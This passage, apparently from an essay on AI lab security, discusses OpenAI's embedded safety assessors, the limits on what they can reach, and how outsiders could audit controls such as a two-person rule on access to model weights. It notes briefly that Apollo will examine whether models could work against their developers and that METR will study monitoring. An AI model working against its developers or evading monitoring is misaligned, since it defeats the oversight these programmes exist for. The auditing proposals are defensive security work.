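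Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have narrow tasks and no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

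Some of these limits have a security justification, since internal chats can reveal both credentials and training methods. But the restrictions also make it harder for an employee to tell an assessor that the two-person rule isn't followed in practice. A company could reduce the security risk by removing credentials from its chat system, which it should do anyway. It could make reporting easier by letting any employee contact the assessors privately about safety or security.

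Apollo will examine whether models could work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring, Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these assignments covers who holds root or how OpenAI approves access, so good results on all four would provide little evidence about whether one employee could copy the weights.

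### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can read the published frameworks and see whether a company has changed them. OpenAI's framework requires it to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. Outsiders can also check some certificates. OpenAI displays badges for SOC 2 and three international standards on security, privacy and AI management.

For a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The company largely chooses and describes those controls itself, and usually shows the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a sound process for managing security risks. A company could hold both even if hundreds of its staff had root access to machines that store model weights. Besides badges for these two, OpenAI displays one for STAR Level One, which is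 a self-assessment.

Broad statements about technology are even harder to check. In a document for governments that might host its data centres, OpenAI says its protections include "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards". That could describe hardware keys for every administrator and encrypted memory on every server, or far more limited measures.

The records that access systems already produce would provide better evidence. A company could report how many people have standing root access to machines that handle weights, how many more can request it, and how many of these people also have a badge for the machine rooms. It could also report how often staff used the emergency override and how long accounts stayed open after their owners left. These figures would show whether access was growing, even if outsiders disagreed about how many people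 should have it.

To test a two-person rule, an auditor could pick 300 root sessions at random and look for a separate approval for each. If all 300 had one, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sessions lacked approval. The sample has to come from the machines' own login records, copied to storage that the administrators can't edit, because the approval service would have no record of a session that bypassed it.

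An auditor should also try to break the rule. With the company's permission, one engineer could try to copy a harmless file stored under the same protections as the weights, without a colleague's help. Another could try to add a name to the list of approvers. The auditor should then check whether the attempts failed and whether anyone raised an alarm. This would be stronger evidence than a sample of ordinary sessions, because sessions in which people follow the rule don't show what happens when someone tries to break it.

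Most of these results could be public. Thieves could use a list of the people who hold root to work out whom to bribe, but they would learn little from how many there are. A detailed description of a failed test could help an attacker until the company had fixed the fault, so the auditor might wait a few months to publish it.
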